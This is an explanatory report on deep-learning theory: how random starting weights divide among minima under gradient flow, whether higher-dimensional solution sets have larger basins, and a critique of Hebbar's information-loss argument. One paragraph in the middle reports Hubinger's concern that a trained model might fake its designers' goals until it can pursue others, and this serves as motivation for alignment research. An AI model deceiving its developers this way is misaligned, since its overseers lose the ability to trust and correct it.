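# Which minimum gradient descent reaches from random starting weights: basin size and the dimension of solution sets

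## The question and the ideas it needs

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks usually have far more weights than the examples can determine, so a great many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well, and some of them behave quite differently on new inputs. Which of these settings training reaches depends on the weights it starts from, which are random. This report examines how random starting weights divide among the possible end points, and whether most starts lead to the sets of solutions with the most dimensions.

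### Weights, loss and descent

A setting of a network's N weights is a point θ in N-dimensional space, just as three numbers fix a point in a room. The training loss L(θ) measures how badly the network with weights θ fits the examples. Most of the work on this question assumes squared error, which is the squared difference between actual and desired output, averaged over the examples. This loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the network fits every example. One can picture it as a height above each point of weight space.

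The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. As η shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a continuous path, called gradient flow, that obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Gradient flow has no randomness, so the starting point determines the end point. Practical training instead takes finite steps and usually estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes it stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

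Only the starting weights remain random. They come from a probability distribution called the initialisation distribution, often an independent Gaussian for each weight. There is no single standard choice. In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) tried uniform draws between 0 and 1, uniform draws between 0 and 0.1, a fixed Gaussian, and a Gaussian whose spread shrinks as the number of inputs to each unit grows.

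Gradient flow stops where the gradient is zero. Such a point is a global minimum if no other weights have lower loss, and a local minimum if no nearby weights do. At a saddle point, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Neural networks have many saddles, partly because swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, and *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) traces a hierarchy of them to that symmetry. Some networks also have local minima that are not global. For a network with one input and one hidden layer that learns a convex, increasing function, *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks* (2022) proves that gradient flow from a random start avoids bad local minima with high probability, though it may stop at a good point that is not optimal. The question about dimension concerns the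 starts from which gradient flow reaches a global minimum.

### Why solutions form continuous sets

Each training example imposes a constraint on the weights. In the simplest model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the constraint is a linear equation. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, give a minimal case with one example, whose inputs and desired output all equal 1. The weights fit this example whenever they add up to 1, so with D weights, the solutions form a flat set of dimension D − 1.

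The dimension of a solution set is the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving it. Its codimension is the number of remaining directions, which here is one. The codimension is in a way more informative than the dimension. Araya and colleagues point out that, however large D is, one can fix almost any direction in weight space and reach a perfect fit by adjusting a single multiplier along it.

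Suppose two examples constrain three weights. The first requires θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ = 1, which is a plane in three-dimensional space. The second has inputs (1, −1, 0) and desired output 0, so it requires θ₁ = θ₂, which is another plane. The two planes cross in a line, made up of the points (t, t, 1 − 2t) for every value of t, so each constraint has removed one dimension.

In general, k independent linear constraints on N weights leave a flat solution set of dimension N − k. A constraint that follows from the others doesn't lower the dimension. If the second example had doubled the first (inputs of 2, desired output 2), it would have defined the same plane, and the solutions would still fill that plane.

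In a neural network the surfaces are curved, but the same count usually holds. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) derives it, as the number of weights minus the number of data points, for networks that are wide enough. If each example has several outputs, each output counts as a constraint (*The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, 2020). Wu and colleagues fitted 5 data points with a 12-layer network of about 18,000 weights. By this count, its solutions form a set with about 17,995 dimensions.

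### The claim about dimension

Vivek Hebbar's AI Alignment Forum post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (May 2022) starts from the observation that solution sets of the same network can differ in dimension. Each training input defines a family of surfaces in weight space on which the network's output for that input stays constant. The network's behaviour on all the training data stays the same as long as the weights stay on one surface from each family. The surfaces for two inputs reduce the dimension of the solution set by two if they cross at an angle, but by only one if they are parallel. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, commented on the post that, with N weights and k data points, one minimum might have N − k directions that leave the fit unchanged and another N − k + 5, as though five of the data points did not matter there.

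Hebbar concluded from this that, "all else being equal", gradient descent should reach a solution set with more dimensions from a larger region of weight space, so training should favour it. In its strongest form, without that qualifier, the claim is that gradient descent reaches the solution set with the most dimensions from most of weight space, and therefore from most random starts.

A volume argument gives good reason to expect gradient descent to favor solution sets of higher dimension. In a space of N weights, the volume of the region within a short distance r of a solution set of dimension m is proportional to r raised to the power N − m. If r is 0.1, each extra dimension multiplies this volume by ten, and five extra dimensions multiply it by 100,000, other things being equal. Once r is small enough, this effect outweighs any ordinary difference in the extent of two sets. If weights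 that start near a set generally flow into it, gradient descent from random starting weights should reach the higher-dimensional set much more often.

The last step is weak because every starting point flows somewhere, including points far from any solution, where r is not small. A related theorem has the same gap. Araya and colleagues prove that a random flat plane of dimension d meets a flat solution set of dimension m with probability zero if d is below N − m, and with probability one otherwise. So when training can move in only a few random directions, solution sets with more dimensions are easier to hit. But ordinary training can move in all N directions. The plane is then the whole space and meets every solution set, so the theorem can't be used to rank them.

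Hebbar qualified the claim. Solution sets generally extend to infinity, so comparing their raw volumes is meaningless, and he suggested weighting volume by the initialisation distribution instead. In the comments he listed what the argument neglected, above all the number of solution sets of each dimension. A footnote to the claim says that the effect was "not at all dominant in very small networks". Later in 2022, the participants in an eight-day research sprint expected the highest-dimensional sets to attract most starting weights, but they reported in *Broad Basins and Data Compression* that this did not happen.

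The broader idea that the size of a minimum's basin determines where training ends is older. A basin is, roughly, all the starting weights from which gradient flow ends in a given place. Wu and colleagues argued in 2017 that minima that generalise well, meaning those that also do well on new data, have basins so much larger than those of poor minima that a random start almost surely lands in one. They made no claim about dimension itself. Their direct evidence was that training ended in a good minimum in every run, with six runs for each combination of network and initialisation. This is weak support for "almost surely", because six successes out of six are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with more than a third of starts leading to poor minima.

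A related idea is the volume hypothesis. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, define it as the claim that, among all weights with zero training error, the ones that generalise well fill a large volume. This volume is made up of solutions, whereas a basin is made up of the starting weights from which training reaches a given minimum, so the two can differ in size. Pakman and colleagues compared gradient training with random sampling of weights that fit the data, using small image classifiers with weights restricted to +1 and −1. The advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600. Where gradient training has an advantage, it cannot simply be reaching solutions in proportion to their volume. The experiment cannot test the role of dimension, because weights restricted to +1 and −1 have no continuous directions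 to count.

Alignment researchers took an interest because good behaviour in training can have more than one cause. A model might behave well because it has the goals its designers intended, or because it is pretending to have them until it can pursue others. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger, who mentored Hebbar's work, argued that behaviour during training cannot distinguish the two, so the outcome depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of the training process towards some solutions over others that fit equally well. If dimension predicted basin size, and basin size predicted the solution found, then geometry might help to predict what kind of policy training produces. Shah gave this as the reason to care, but added that the evidence he knew of that training favours flatter basins had not seemed conclusive to him. A more ambitious hope was to shape the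 loss so that some simple algorithm with aligned behaviour had a much larger basin. *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* describes that hope and casts doubt on it, because gradient descent may be improving two algorithms at once while only one of them shows in the landscape. The underlying concern has continued since the 2022 posts. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that when the target is as complex as human values, a preference for simpler solutions may lead to dangerous ones.

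### Between sets and within a set

"Which solution does training find?" can mean two things, and the claim about dimension answers only one of them. If the solutions form separate sets, the question can be which set a starting point leads to. Within a single connected set, it can be where the flow converges.

In the three-weight example, the solutions form a single line, and every starting point flows to it, so the start determines only where on the line the flow ends. The gradient is always a combination of the two input vectors, (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0), which are both perpendicular to the line. The flow therefore never moves the weights along the line, and it ends at the point on the line closest to the start. From (0, 0, 0) it ends at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and from (1, 1, −2) it ends at (4/3, 4/3, −5/3). Both solutions fit the data perfectly, but on a new input (0, 0, 1) their outputs are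 1/3 and −5/3. So which point the flow reaches within one set can matter a good deal for behaviour, and the dimension of the set does not determine that point.

The starting weights can determine which of several separate solution sets training reaches, as in a network with two weights, u and v, that multiplies its input by u and then by v. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and desired output 1, and the loss is ½(uv − 1)². The solutions satisfy uv = 1, a curve with two separate branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The origin is a saddle: the loss falls if u and v move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move with opposite signs. Under gradient flow the sum u + v never changes sign, so starts with a positive sum end on the positive branch and starts with a negative sum end on the negative branch. Starts with u + v = 0, which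 have probability zero, converge to the saddle. If the starting weights are independent Gaussians centred on zero, half the starts end on each branch.

Where the flow ends on a branch follows a different rule, because u² − v² stays constant throughout. A start at (0.1, 0.1) ends at (1, 1), and a start at (2, 0) ends near (2.06, 0.49). Making the starting weights smaller moves the end point towards (1, 1) on the positive branch or (−1, −1) on the negative one. Half of the starts still reach each branch, so evidence about the position on a branch can easily be mistaken for evidence about the choice of branch, or the reverse.

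Separate sets of solutions can also become connected as a network grows. With a second hidden unit, the condition becomes u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ = 1. Rotating (u₁, u₂) and (v₁, v₂) through the same angle keeps that sum at 1, and half a turn carries the weights from the old positive branch to the old negative one without leaving the solutions, so the two branches now belong to one connected set. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* studies this effect in two-layer networks wider than the fit requires, and shows how the flat pieces that make up the set of global minima join one another. Where all the pieces join, gradient descent has only one set of solutions to reach, and the claim about dimension can only be about different parts of that set.

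## How starting weights divide among minima

### Basins and their shares

Because gradient flow is deterministic, each starting point θ₀ has at most one end point. Write φ(θ₀) for that end point, the limit of the path that starts at θ₀. The basin of a solution set S is then the set of all starts that φ sends into S:

B(S) = {θ₀ : φ(θ₀) lies in S}.

Mathematicians call this the preimage of S under φ. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) call it the global stable set when S is a single end point of gradient descent.

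If μ is the initialisation distribution, the basin share of S is μ(B(S)), the probability that a random start lies in the basin of S. The shares of all possible S define the pushforward of μ under φ, which is the probability distribution of end points the flow reaches when starting weights are drawn from μ.

A starting point cannot lie in the basins of two separate solution sets, because only one path of steepest descent leaves each point. Other algorithms have different basins. Asenjo, Stevenson and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Basins of Attraction for Different Minimization Algorithms*, mapped 170,607 starting positions of a three-atom model with four stable arrangements. The conjugate gradient method, which also uses previous search directions, reached a different arrangement from steepest descent for 22.9 per cent of the starts. The share of starts in a basin therefore depends on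 the algorithm, which in this section is gradient flow.

### Two minima on a line

The simplest case has one weight x and the loss L(x) = x²(1 − x)², which is zero at its two minima, x = 0 and x = 1. The derivative is 2x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), so the only other stationary point is x = 1/2, a local maximum between the minima. Gradient flow converges to 0 from any start below 1/2 and to 1 from any start above 1/2.

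The two minima look the same from close by. They have the same loss, the same dimension (zero) and the same curvature, since the second derivative is 2 at both. Their shares can still differ enormously, depending on the initialisation distribution:

| Starting distribution of x | Share of the minimum at 0 | Share of the minimum at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 52.0% | 48.0% |
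| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | almost 100% | about 3 in 10 million |
| Gaussian, mean 1/2, any standard deviation | 50% | 50% |

With a standard deviation of 0.1, a starting point must be five standard deviations above the mean to cross the boundary, which explains the last figure in the third row. The loss is the same in all four rows.

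Comparing the sizes of the basins directly doesn't remove this dependence, because both basins here are half-lines of infinite length. Cutting them off at a large distance doesn't help either, because the answer depends on where they are cut. As R grows, the basin of the minimum at 1 approaches half the length of the interval from −R to R, but two thirds of the interval from −R to 2R.

Volume works as a measure of probability in some parts of physics. *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction* (Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues, 2016) equates the probability of a stable packing of spheres with the volume of its basin. The method requires the basin to be bounded, so that its volume is finite. The half-lines above and the basins of most network losses are unbounded, so they have to be weighted by a probability distribution instead.

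A basin's share of starting weights therefore depends on both the landscape and the initialisation distribution, so a theorem proved for one distribution may not hold for another. *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks* notes that the basins of non-global minima keep a positive probability in general, and its proof that gradient flow avoids the bad ones applies only to a special distribution. In one version of the result, training changes only the biases, which are constants added inside the units. The spread of the hidden units' starting weights and biases grows faster than the square of the number of units, while the spread of the output weights shrinks.

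### A curve of minima in the plane

Most solution sets of large networks are continuous, and for these the share of a set and the share of a point come apart. The earlier two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)² shows how. Its gradient flow is

du/dt = v(1 − uv), dv/dt = u(1 − uv).

Multiplying the first equation by 2u and the second by 2v gives the same right-hand side, which is why the difference u² − v² keeps its starting value, c. The flow has to end where uv = 1 and u² − v² = c both hold. Substituting v = 1/u gives u⁴ − cu² − 1 = 0, which Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solve as

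u² = ½(c + √(c² + 4)).

A start at (1, 0) has c = 1. Then u² is about 1.618, and the flow ends at about (1.272, 0.786).

Adding the two equations gives d(u + v)/dt = (u + v)(1 − uv). The sum u + v grows or shrinks in proportion to itself, so it never changes sign, and the line u = −v therefore separates the basins of the two branches.

The starts that reach the point (1.272, 0.786) are exactly those with u² − v² = 1 and u + v > 0, which form one arm of a hyperbola. A curve has no area, so a Gaussian start lands on it with probability zero. The same holds for every other solution. For example, the basin of (1, 1) is the half-line u = v > 0. But the basins of all the points on the positive branch together fill the half-plane u + v > 0, where a Gaussian start lands with probability one half.

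More generally, suppose that a solution set has dimension m and that the loss curves upwards in all N − m directions leading away from it. The starting weights that lead to a given point of the set form a surface of dimension N − m. Together, the surfaces for all the points in the set fill a region of dimension N. In the two-weight network, N is 2 and m is 1, so each solution has a one-dimensional basin. The count can fail where the curvature is zero in some of the directions leading away from the set.

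A fair test of the claim about dimension has to compare whole solution sets. Comparing single points would always favour an isolated minimum, whatever share of starting weights leads to each set. An isolated minimum has m = 0, so its basin has full dimension and normally a positive probability of being reached, while any single point on a larger solution set has probability zero.

One can still calculate the probability of ending on a given part of a solution set. If the starting weights u and v are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, u² − v² lies between −1 and 1 for about 59 per cent of starts. By symmetry, half of these starts, or about 30 per cent of all starts, end on the arc of the positive branch between (0.786, 1.272) and (1.272, 0.786). The rest of that branch is infinitely long, but only about 20 per cent of all starts end there.

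### When the flow has a limit

The definition of φ assumes that each path converges to a point, but a decreasing loss does not guarantee this. A smooth loss can contain a groove that spirals towards a circle, so that the flow descends along it forever without converging to any single point.

Łojasiewicz's theorem rules this out for a large class of losses. If the loss is analytic and a gradient flow stays within a bounded region, the flow converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero (Bah, Rauhut and colleagues, 2019, *Learning deep linear neural networks*). An analytic function equals a power series around each point. Polynomials are analytic, and so are squared-error losses of networks built from analytic functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the larger of its input and zero, is not analytic because it has a kink.

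The proof rests on a lower bound for the gradient. Let ℓ be the loss minus its value at a critical point. For an analytic loss there are constants κ > 0 and a, with 0 ≤ a < 1, such that ‖∇L‖ ≥ κℓᵃ near the critical point while ℓ is positive. Along the flow, ℓ falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², and therefore

d(ℓ¹⁻ᵃ)/dt = −(1 − a)ℓ⁻ᵃ‖∇L‖² ≤ −κ(1 − a)‖∇L‖.

The speed of the flow is ‖∇L‖. While the path stays in that neighbourhood, it can travel at most a further ℓ¹⁻ᵃ/(κ(1 − a)). This distance is finite, so the path converges instead of circling for ever.

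The other condition is that the path stays bounded. In the two-weight network, the solutions lie on a hyperbola that extends to infinity, so the weights can be arbitrarily large even when the loss is low. During training, however, u² − v² stays constant, and uv stays bounded because the loss never rises. The identity (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4(uv)² then shows that the weights stay bounded too. Bah and colleagues use the matrix version of this argument to prove that gradient flow converges in linear networks of any depth, provided that the training inputs span the input space.

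### Why almost no starts end at ordinary saddles

Gradient descent that converges to a critical point could still be converging to a saddle. A saddle is strict if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has a negative eigenvalue there, so that the loss decreases quadratically in at least one direction. At the origin of the two-weight network, the Hessian has eigenvalue −1 in the direction (1, 1) and eigenvalue 1 in the direction (1, −1), so the origin is a strict saddle.

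Lee and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle. They assume that the initialisation distribution has a density, that the Hessian is bounded, and that the step size is small enough relative to that bound. The density assumption matters because gradient descent starts at the saddle and stays there if both weights in the two-weight network are set to exactly zero.

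For a quadratic loss, each step multiplies the component of the weights along an eigenvector of the Hessian by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the eigenvalue. The component shrinks if λ is positive and grows if λ is negative. A start converges to the saddle only if its component in every growing direction is exactly zero, which almost never happens with random weights. For a general loss, the stable manifold theorem shows that the exceptional starts near the saddle lie on a surface that may be curved but still has fewer than N dimensions. Starts from further away can reach the saddle only by entering this surface. Tracing the steps backwards from the surface finds all of these starts, and they also have probability zero because the backward map takes sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume.

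This reasoning deals with one saddle at a time and extends to countably many, but symmetric losses often have continuous families of saddles. Uncountably many sets of probability zero can together have positive probability, just as the hyperbolas above together fill a half-plane. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, proved that the starting points from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle have zero volume, even when the saddles form a continuous family. They also replaced the requirement that the Hessian be bounded everywhere, which even a cubic polynomial violates, with a bound on a convex region that gradient descent never leaves. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers other algorithms, such as mirror descent and block coordinate descent, and Bah and colleagues extend the result to gradient flow.

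In some models, almost every start leads to a global minimum. *On the Impact of Overparameterization* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2023) studies a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. The network is trained to match a "teacher" network of the same kind, using the average loss over Gaussian inputs. All local minima of this loss are global. If the network has at least as many hidden units as the teacher, gradient flow therefore leads it to reproduce the teacher's outputs with probability one.

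Such theorems give the total share of starting weights that lead to minima, but not how that share divides among them. For the loss x²(1 − x)², which has minima at 0 and 1, the conclusion holds whether the starts split evenly or only 3 in 10 million reach one of the minima.

### Degenerate saddles

The theorem does not apply if the Hessian at a saddle has no negative eigenvalue. Such a saddle is called non-strict, or degenerate, and it can attract a large share of starts. Take one weight x and the loss

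L(x) = x⁴/4 + x³/3 + 1/12,

whose derivative is x²(x + 1). The only minimum is at x = −1, where the loss is zero. At x = 0 the slope and the curvature both vanish, although the loss continues to fall on the left. Gradient flow from any positive x moves left, slows down and converges to 0, where the loss is still 1/12. If the start is Gaussian with mean 0, half of the probability ends at this degenerate saddle.

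Degenerate saddles occur in real network architectures. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (2021) states that every linear network with at least three layers of weights has them. Bah and colleagues show that the entire Hessian is zero at the origin of such a network. Their convergence theorem is therefore weaker for deeper networks. With two layers of weights, almost every start leads to a global minimum. With three or more, the theorem shows only that almost every start leads to a product matrix that is the best possible for its rank (its number of independent rows), without determining that rank. *Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this does not rule out the flow ending at the zero matrix. Bah and colleagues conjecture that almost every start reaches a global minimum at any depth. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks*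 (2021) finds the same difference between two layers and three or more when gradient descent takes finite steps.

A conservation law can sometimes settle cases that the general theorem doesn't cover. Adding a third weight to the earlier network makes the loss ½(uvw − 1)². At any critical point that is not a solution, at least two of the three weights are zero, since otherwise some component of the gradient would be nonzero. The flow conserves the differences between the squares of the weights. If two weights end at zero, their squares were equal at the start, so the start lay on one of the planes u = ±v, v = ±w or u = ±w. These planes have zero volume, so almost every start reaches a solution, even though the origin is degenerate.

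Gradient descent can take a very long time to leave a saddle, even if it avoids the saddle in the limit. If the weights all start at 0.001, gradient flow takes about 6 units of time to raise them to 0.5 in the two-weight network and about 1,000 in the three-weight one. Wendin and Altafini warn that training may stop too early on such plateaus. A run of fixed length can then appear to have ended at a saddle, even though the share of starting weights that converge to it is zero.

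### Solutions at infinity

Łojasiewicz's theorem requires a bounded path, but in some networks the loss can keep falling only if the weights grow without bound. An example is a network with a single weight w, output 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) (the logistic function), desired output 1 and squared error. The output approaches 1 as w grows but never equals it. Gradient flow therefore increases w from every start, with w eventually growing like half the logarithm of time, and the loss tends to zero without reaching it. Because the loss has no minimum, there is no solution set and no basin, although training succeeds from every start.

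Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, prove that for a wide class of smooth networks, either the weights converge to a critical point, or their norm (their overall size) goes to infinity while the loss approaches one of finitely many values. The weights therefore cannot oscillate forever. The theorem covers common activation functions (the nonlinear functions inside the units), including the logistic function, the hyperbolic tangent and GELU, which is a smooth relative of ReLU.

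They then show that divergence is unavoidable in some regression problems. Suppose the desired outputs come from a polynomial of degree two or more, and the data set is large enough for the given network. The networks grow at most linearly for large inputs, so none of them can equal the polynomial everywhere or fit a large enough data set exactly. But a network of sufficient fixed size can approximate the polynomial as closely as one likes. To approximate x², for instance, two units can use tiny input weights ε and −ε. Adding their outputs cancels the linear terms and leaves a small quadratic term, which output weights of order 1/ε² scale up to the right size. A closer fit needs a smaller ε and hence larger output weights. The loss therefore has infimum zero but never reaches it, and every gradient flow that gets below a certain positive loss diverges.

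The theorem does not establish how many random starts get below that level. Kranz and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on polynomials, averaging over 20 random initialisations, and saw the norm of the weights grow as the loss fell. They saw the same with handwritten digits and two differential equations, averaging over five initialisations. Diverging weights would grow in this way during a finite run, but so could weights that later converge to a distant minimum. The proof applies only to gradient flow, and the result has exceptions. With ReLU units the polynomial problem does have global minima, and a penalty on the squared size of the weights guarantees a minimum in any of these networks.

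The polynomial result is also consistent with the large solution sets of networks that have more weights than constraints. It requires a data set that is large relative to the network, and exact fits generally exist in the opposite case. The problem is more common for classifiers. Even a linear classifier with a logistic output can improve its fit indefinitely by enlarging its weights if it can separate the training classes.

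Gradient descent from random starting weights may reach a solution set, but it may also converge to a local minimum that is not global or to a degenerate saddle, or never converge to a finite point. The basin shares of the solution sets add up to one only if these other outcomes have probability zero.

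## Counting the dimensions of a solution set

Subtracting the number of independent constraints from the number of weights also works for a nonlinear network if we first replace the curved constraints with linear approximations near a given solution. This gives the exact dimension of the solution set at most solutions, but only an upper limit at some.

### The Jacobian and the submersion theorem

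For a network with N weights, one output and k training examples, the outputs on all the examples form a single function F(θ) = (f(θ, x₁), …, f(θ, xₖ)), which maps N weights to k numbers. The solutions are the weights θ for which F(θ) = y, where y lists the desired outputs. If the network has several outputs per example, k is the total number of outputs across all examples.

The Jacobian J of F is a k × N matrix whose row i is the gradient of the network's output on example i. A small step δ changes the outputs by approximately Jδ, so the outputs stay fixed to first order when Jδ = 0. The rank of J is its number of linearly independent rows, and the steps with Jδ = 0 form a space of dimension N − rank J.

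If J has full rank k at a solution, the solutions near it form a smooth surface of dimension N − k, by the submersion theorem. Full rank means that some k columns of J are independent. By the implicit function theorem, the corresponding k weights are then smooth functions of the other N − k, which can vary freely. In the two-weight network with uv = 1, the Jacobian is (v, u), which is never zero on the curve. Solving for v gives v = 1/u, and the solution set has dimension 2 − 1 = 1.

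The Jacobian usually has full rank, which *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* derives from Sard's theorem for networks with smooth activation functions. The lists y for which some solution has a Jacobian of lower rank have zero volume in total in the space of all lists. An arbitrarily small change to the desired outputs can therefore give a solution set that is either empty or has dimension N − k everywhere.

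For almost every choice of desired outputs, all the solution sets of such a network have the same dimension, so dimension cannot explain why gradient descent reaches one rather than another. Their dimensions can differ only when the desired outputs are special, as they often are in classification, where many examples share exactly the same label.

### A network whose rank varies

Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with one hidden ReLU unit and output b·ReLU(ax + c) + d. It has four weights, and the inputs 0, 1 and 2 give three constraints. The unit is active on an input if ax + c is positive there. The rank of the Jacobian depends on which inputs activate it:

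| Inputs that activate the unit | Usual rank of J | 4 − rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Only 0, or only 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

When all three inputs activate the unit, the outputs lie on a straight line, so any two determine the third and one constraint is redundant.

A single solution set can have parts with different dimensions. Suppose all three desired outputs are 1. The network fits them if d = 1 and the unit is inactive. Then a, b and c can vary freely within a region, so this part of the set has three dimensions. The network also fits them if the unit is active on every input, b = 0 and d = 1. Only a and c are then free, so this part has two dimensions. But if the desired outputs change slightly to 1, 1.01 and 1.03, the only solutions are a = −2c, b = −0.01/c and d = 1 with c negative. These form a curve, so the small change removes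 every part with more than one dimension.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove a general version for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. Outside a set of zero volume, the weight space splits into finitely many open regions, and the rank of J is constant within each. By the constant rank theorem, the solution set near any solution in these regions has dimension exactly N − rank J, even if the rank is below k. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) named this rank the "batch functional dimension", and *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) interprets it as the number of effective trainable parameters for a given batch of inputs.

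Solution sets normally have zero volume, so a theorem that holds for all weights except a set of zero volume can fail at a solution. The theorem also describes only the neighbourhood of a point. Araya and colleagues note that explicitly describing the full solution set is still an open problem for deep ReLU networks.

### From the Jacobian to the Hessian

Researchers often count flat directions with the Hessian of the loss instead of the Jacobian of the outputs. For the squared error L = (1/k)‖F − y‖², the gradient is (2/k)Jᵀ(F − y). Differentiating again gives

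H = (2/k)[JᵀJ + Σᵢ (Fᵢ − yᵢ)∇²Fᵢ].

The second term contains the remaining errors Fᵢ − yᵢ. At a perfect fit they are all zero, so H = (2/k)JᵀJ. Then vᵀHv = (2/k)‖Jv‖² for any direction v, which is zero exactly when Jv = 0. The Hessian and the Jacobian therefore have the same flat directions and the same rank. In the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)², every entry of the Hessian at (1, 1) is 1. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 is (1, −1), which is tangent to the solution curve.

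Hebbar first stated that the Hessian and the Jacobian have the same rank at any local minimum. Spencer Becker-Kahn questioned the derivation in the comments, and after the discussion the claim covered only minima with a perfect fit. It can fail at other minima. For example, a network with one weight x, output x² and desired output −1 has loss (x² + 1)², which has a minimum at x = 0. The Jacobian is zero there, but the second derivative of the loss is 4. The claim also depends on the form of the loss. Replacing the squared error (uv − 1)² with (uv − 1)⁴ leaves the solution curve and the Jacobian unchanged, but makes the Hessian zero everywhere on the curve.

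### The information-loss argument

Hebbar's argument starts from an upper limit on the dimension of a smooth solution set. Moving along the set leaves every training output unchanged, so each direction v tangent to it satisfies Jv = 0, and the set has at most N − rank J dimensions. A set with more than N − k dimensions must therefore have a Jacobian of rank below k, which means that the output gradients for different training inputs are linearly dependent. Hebbar looked for the cause of this dependence in how networks discard information.

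Suppose m training inputs produce identical activations at some layer, and p weights come before that layer. The later layers perform the same computation for all m inputs, so the inputs' gradients agree in every later weight and can differ only in the p earlier ones. The m gradients therefore span at most p + 1 dimensions. If m is greater than p + 1, they must be linearly dependent.

Hebbar stated the guarantee for m greater than p, which is off by one. A network with output w/(1 + e⁻ᵃˣ) shows why. With a = 0 and w = 2, its output is 1 for every input, but its gradients with respect to (a, w) on the inputs 1 and 2 are (½, ½) and (1, ½), which are independent. The Jacobian therefore has full rank, so if both desired outputs are 1, this solution is an isolated point.

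ReLU units make the effect stronger, because an inactive unit also blocks the gradient with respect to its incoming weights. In the one-unit network above, all three gradients become (0, 0, 0, 1) when the unit is inactive, since only d still affects the outputs. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues describe a similar case in deeper networks. A unit in the second hidden layer or later receives only nonnegative activations. If its bias and all its incoming weights are negative, it outputs zero on every possible input, and small changes to those weights have no effect. Because this holds throughout an open region of weight space, the extra flat directions add dimensions to the solution set.

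A network that fits the data perfectly can lose information in this exact way only if the inputs it merges have the same desired output, because identical activations lead to identical outputs. So this requires the special data that Sard's theorem excludes. If the desired outputs differ slightly, a network that merges the inputs can still have a very small loss, but it is no longer a solution.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also found that the rank typically fell during training on images of handwritten digits. This is consistent with the claim that training tends to reach solution sets with more dimensions, but does not test it. The measurements compare earlier and later weights within a run, not alternative solutions. The networks were also trained with cross-entropy, a classification loss that stayed slightly above zero even when they classified every training image correctly.

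### Becker-Kahn's criticism and Hebbar's reply

The weak step in the argument is from low rank to high dimension. Hebbar acknowledges in a footnote to his post that low rank bounds the dimension on only one side, though he thought that high dimension often followed. He is less careful in the short version of the post, where he describes networks that discard enough information early on as "guaranteed" to lie on sets of particularly high dimension.

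Becker-Kahn published a longer criticism in September 2022. His main mathematical objection was that a Jacobian without full rank generally reveals little about the shape of the solution set. Two weights x and y and a single constraint are enough to see this. Each constraint below has a Jacobian of zero at the origin, and its squared error has a Hessian of zero there. The upper limit on the dimension is therefore 2 in every row:

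| Constraint | Solution set | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² = 0 | The origin alone | 0 |
| xy = 0 | Two lines that cross at the origin | 1 |
| x² = 0 | One line | 1 |
| 0 = 0 (the output ignores both weights) | The whole plane | 2 |

With x² + y² = 0, the rank drops but the solution set has fewer dimensions than the usual N − k = 1. With xy = 0, the Jacobian is (y, x), which has rank 1 on both lines except where they cross. The constant rank theorem requires the same rank throughout a neighbourhood, so constant rank along the solution set is not enough. For example, the Jacobian of x² = 0 is zero all along the line x = 0 but nonzero on either side of it. Only the last row meets the theorem's condition at the origin.

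Crossings like this occur in ordinary networks. A two-weight linear network has to satisfy xy = 0 when its desired output is zero. In the one-unit network with all desired outputs equal to 1, the surface of solutions with b = 0 meets the surface of solutions with a = 0 at a = b = 0 if c is positive. Each surface has two dimensions, but the Jacobian has rank 1 where they cross, so the upper limit on the dimension there is 3.

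Becker-Kahn's second objection was that the argument uses almost no facts about neural networks. It treats F as an arbitrary smooth function, so he expected it to yield only simple facts about smooth functions in general. A substantial result would have to use specifics such as the random initialisation, gradient descent or the structure of the layers. He had also warned in the comments that "information loss" might be little more than another name for low rank. In the one-unit example, the phrase has some meaning of its own because a specific mechanism causes the rank to fall. In the logistic example, the network loses all information about its input while the rank stays full, so information loss and low rank are not the same.

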